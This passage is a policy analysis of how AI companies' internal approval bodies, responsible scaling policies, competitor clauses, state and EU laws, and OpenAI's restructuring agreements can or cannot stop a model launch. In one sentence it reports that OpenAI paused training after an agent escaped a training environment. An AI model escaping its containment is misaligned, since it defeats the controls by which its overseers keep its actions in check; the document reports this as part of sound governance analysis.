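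Some refusals do become public, such as OpenAI's pauses in 2026. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected outside views on a halted release. But companies have reasons to publicise refusals that make them look careful and to keep quiet about those that would reveal a weak product or a dispute among executives. TSB's postponement in 2017 is easier to interpret because investigators later examined it together with the approval that failed.

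The cases can therefore show how approval bodies fail under pressure, but not how often. To estimate the frequency, an auditor would need a list of every launch that came up for approval, including those that teams withdrew before a meeting, each with its original and final planned dates. If approvers delayed launches about as often whether or not the company had announced a date, that would be encouraging. If delays almost disappeared once a date was public, the approvers would probably be giving way to pressure.

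## What holds a company to its own approval rules?

An approval body that refuses a launch needs a way to enforce its refusal. Suppose an AI company finishes a model on Monday, its reviewers object on Tuesday, and its chief executive is determined to release it on Friday anyway. Control of money, company policy, the law or the corporate charter might stop the release, but some of these could do much more than others by Friday.

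### Control of money and computing

The bank's investment review board can stop a project without persuading the head of payments. If it refuses the next payment, the supplier stops work and there is no new system to launch. OMB has similar power over federal agencies' IT budgets, though it has been reluctant to use it.

A company can release a finished model without the next payment, because it has already paid for the training. Running the model takes servers, but if customers simply switch from the old model, the company can use the servers it already has. A board that controls only spending might therefore never receive a request to approve.

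Control of spending has more force before training, when a refusal means that the model won't exist. Anthropic made this kind of decision when it delayed pre-training by six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that the company wanted to meet a higher standard of alignment and security first, and that no incident had prompted the delay. The company also moved more than 100 staff to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

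Refusing computing power may save a company hardly any money if it has already reserved the chips. At $10 million a day, leaving them idle for six weeks would waste $420 million. The company would probably use them to serve customers or run safety experiments instead, but it pays for them either way. The board should therefore approve hours of computing rather than dollars.

Approving computing budgets only partly controls the release of a finished model. The approvers decide when they know least about what the model will be able to do, and by the time the model is ready for release, the computing they approved has been used. They still control the computing for the next model. Suppose that releasing a month early would earn $40 million, but the approvers would respond by delaying the next training run by six weeks. If competitors are close behind, that delay could cost far more than $40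 million, so the chief executive would have a reason to wait. This works only if the chief executive can't overrule the approvers on computing, and in most AI companies the chief executive presumably can. It also doesn't cover improvements that need little new training.

A technical lock might work better than a budget. OpenAI lists approval by several people among the controls that protect the weights of its unreleased models. A company could control launches the same way, so that nobody could copy a model to the public servers until the risk officer had entered a key. The chief executive could order engineers to remove the lock, but they would know what they were being asked to do, and the system would record the removal.

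### Anthropic's change of policy

According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with two lists, one of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do.

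Anthropic's recommendations for all developers and its plans for itself differ most for models that could automate AI research. It recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that using or stealing the model won't make anyone, including teams backed by the most powerful states, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The safeguards should restrain even the developer's own chief executive. Anthropic's plans for itself include ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and externally reviewed Risk Reports. These measures are useful, but Anthropic could carry out all of them and still be unable to make the argument it recommends.

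Anthropic's reason was the collective-action problem, in which a careful developer that pauses alone lets careless ones set the pace. The company conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's policy still promises a delay in some situations. One is when Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model. Another is when it has strong evidence that *all* competitors with such models can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic would then match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying its own work until it could. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it but not necessarily a delay.

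None of these promises applies if Anthropic has several close competitors and one of them is careless, which seems the most likely situation. If Anthropic had four close competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of having a strong safety case, there would be only a 41% chance (0.8⁴) that all four had one.

### The defence and the critics

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the original idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic in January 2025, and led the work on the new policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) points out that Anthropic could always revise its commitments, but accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. In his account, the policies were supposed to push companies to build safeguards, try out practices that governments might later require, and build agreement about the risks, and a voluntary pause was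 never a main goal.

He thinks the old policy succeeded at the first of these when the target was within reach. It led many departments to cooperate on making Claude harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, which he doubts would have happened otherwise. But the next levels seemed to require protecting model weights from state-backed attackers, perhaps within two years. He saw no plausible way to do that without a pause that might last for years, or security measures so strict they would have much the same effect.

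Karnofsky also argues that there is a wide gap between being unable to show that a risk is low and being able to show that it is high. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models added little to the risk of such weapons. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks that if the company had stopped work on that basis, outsiders might have seen it as raising a false alarm.

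He also worried that the old rules distorted the company's risk assessments. That is plausible, because finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have stopped work for years.

Critics worry that companies will do the wrong thing when it matters most, so they want companies' promises to be as rigid as possible. Karnofsky calls this worry fair up to a point. A vague promise leaves room for people to talk themselves into a launch.

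The delay in November supports both sides. Anthropic paused although its policy didn't require it to, which suggests that a company can show restraint under a flexible policy. But Anthropic judged that it could wait six weeks even though Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. So a binding promise to pause for some weeks to meet a stated standard was apparently realistic, even if a promise to pause for years may not have been.

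### Changing the rule by Friday

The chief executive in the example may not need to break the policy, because the company can amend it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. If the board agreed, the company could therefore change a rule on Thursday and release a model under it on Friday.

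Material changes to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish company's board "for oversight". OpenAI publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days of the update, so the public might learn of a weaker rule only after a launch that relied on it.

A company that can easily amend its policy may strengthen it as well as weaken it. Between February and July, Anthropic gave its trust the power to approve outside reviewers, whereas before it only had to consult the trust. It also widened its definition of novel biological and chemical weapons, which had covered only those far worse than COVID-19, to include those comparable with it. But it narrowed its promise to show complete Risk Reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, and now promises to show them to at least 200 employees.

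A policy also has force if employees can report that the company has broken it. Anthropic's staff can report anonymously, and to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board gets quarterly updates on these reports, which are useful for spotting patterns but too slow for a release due within days. For a serious breach, the company commits to notifying the board promptly once it has substantiated the report.

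### What a rival's release permits

OpenAI's 2025 clause on competitors applies only after a rival has actually released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which makes it narrower than Anthropic's change.

Once that has happened, the clause could let OpenAI weaken its safeguards considerably. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of attempts at misuse and the rival's block 50%. OpenAI could drop to 60% and still be more protective than the rival, as the clause requires, and OpenAI itself judges whether the change adds meaningfully to the overall risk. If every developer adopted the same clause, the others could all lower their safeguards to just above the level of the least careful one.

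The clause would therefore stop Friday's launch only if no rival had launched first, or if the company was unwilling to announce that it was lowering its standards.

### Limits that companies share

Agreement among the companies would remove the excuse that a rival will go ahead anyway. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold.

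OpenAI has some evidence that acting alone puts it at a competitive disadvantage. It paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a training environment, and it describes the disadvantage as real (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

The proposed measure of progress is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

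perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of words and pieces of words in a test passage, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower perplexity.

Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, but the result depends on the passage. A company close to a limit would have a reason to choose difficult text to make its model look less capable, so somebody else would have to hold the test passages and run the test. The score also does not reflect what a model can do with tools, which matters a great deal for break-ins.

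In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) thinks the proposal amounts to having no limits. That is a little harsh, because having to demonstrate safeguards at each threshold would be a real limit if an outsider judged the demonstration. But OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, as Constantin notes, and the proposal couldn't delay a launch until it does.

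In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September call for a slowdown, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all. He observes that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. A leader gains from rules that keep competitors in their current positions. That doesn't make the rules wrong, but it is a good reason for someone else to write them. Anthropic similarly states in its policy that third parties should ultimately decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate.

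### What the law can enforce

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act require large developers to have written procedures for severe risks. None of them requires developers to get a regulator's approval before an ordinary release.

| Law | Internal governance | Enforcer | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a framework, follow it, and have internal practices to make sure staff carry it out | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
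| New York RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar framework and reporting duties | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Under the code, assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and checking systemic risk, with enough resources | European Commission, since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

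The American fines are small for a frontier company. A model that earns $500 million a year brings in $1 million about every 18 hours. A chief executive who cared only about money would pay the fine and launch, even though a court might find several violations and a lawsuit would be embarrassing.

The European fine is more serious. A company with a turnover of $40 billion could owe $1.2 billion, so the same launch would lose money on average if the chance of the full fine were above about 42%. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal. But the code is voluntary, and a company can try to show in another way that it complies with the Act. It could also release the model outside the EU first.

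California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. This makes the framework legally binding, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, argues that OpenAI has done so. It considers OpenAI's framework for the California law, the Frontier Governance Framework, a weaker version of the company's Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework leaves out the duty to stop developing a model that reaches a Critical threshold, and it doesn't give the Safety Advisory Group the job of judging whether safeguards are sufficient.

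Anthropic addresses the California law in a separate document, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy isn't automatically a breach of the law. This separation is reasonable, because a company may want to experiment with ambitious rules without risking a fine for each mistake. California also forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which should discourage a company from advertising rules it ignores. But the rules on who may approve a release are mostly in the documents with less legal force.

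### OpenAI's restructuring agreements

In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, under the control of a nonprofit. In return, OpenAI made several commitments, including one about how its directors decide safety and security matters. They must consider only the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, not shareholders' financial interests.

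OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board, can halt a release or require the company to reduce a risk. The Preparedness Framework describes a much weaker power because OpenAI hasn't updated the document since before the restructuring.

The committee has used its authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He said the company had not pushed back. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show what would happen if the chief executive refused a request. The public also doesn't know which models the committee delayed, or why.

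Not For Private Gain assessed 20 OpenAI commitments in September 2026. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed compliant on eight, for which there was little public evidence either way. It found possible breaches of three: putting the mission first on safety, giving the nonprofit enough resources, and having a majority of independent directors. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The campaign opposed the restructuring, so its doubts are unsurprising, but it credits OpenAI where it finds evidence of compliance.

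The campaign's most practical concern is staffing. The committee's members work part-time, and the campaign found no public sign that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to helping them oversee the company. The members can't stop a launch if they only learn about it afterward. OpenAI also hasn't published the contract that defines the committee's power, so outsiders don't know which decisions count as "safety and security".

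If the company defied the committee, the attorneys general could try to enforce the agreements, though probably not within a week. The nonprofit could also remove the company's directors, but in September nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sat on the company's board, so they would have been voting on whether to remove themselves. The agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to name a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board, which would help a little.
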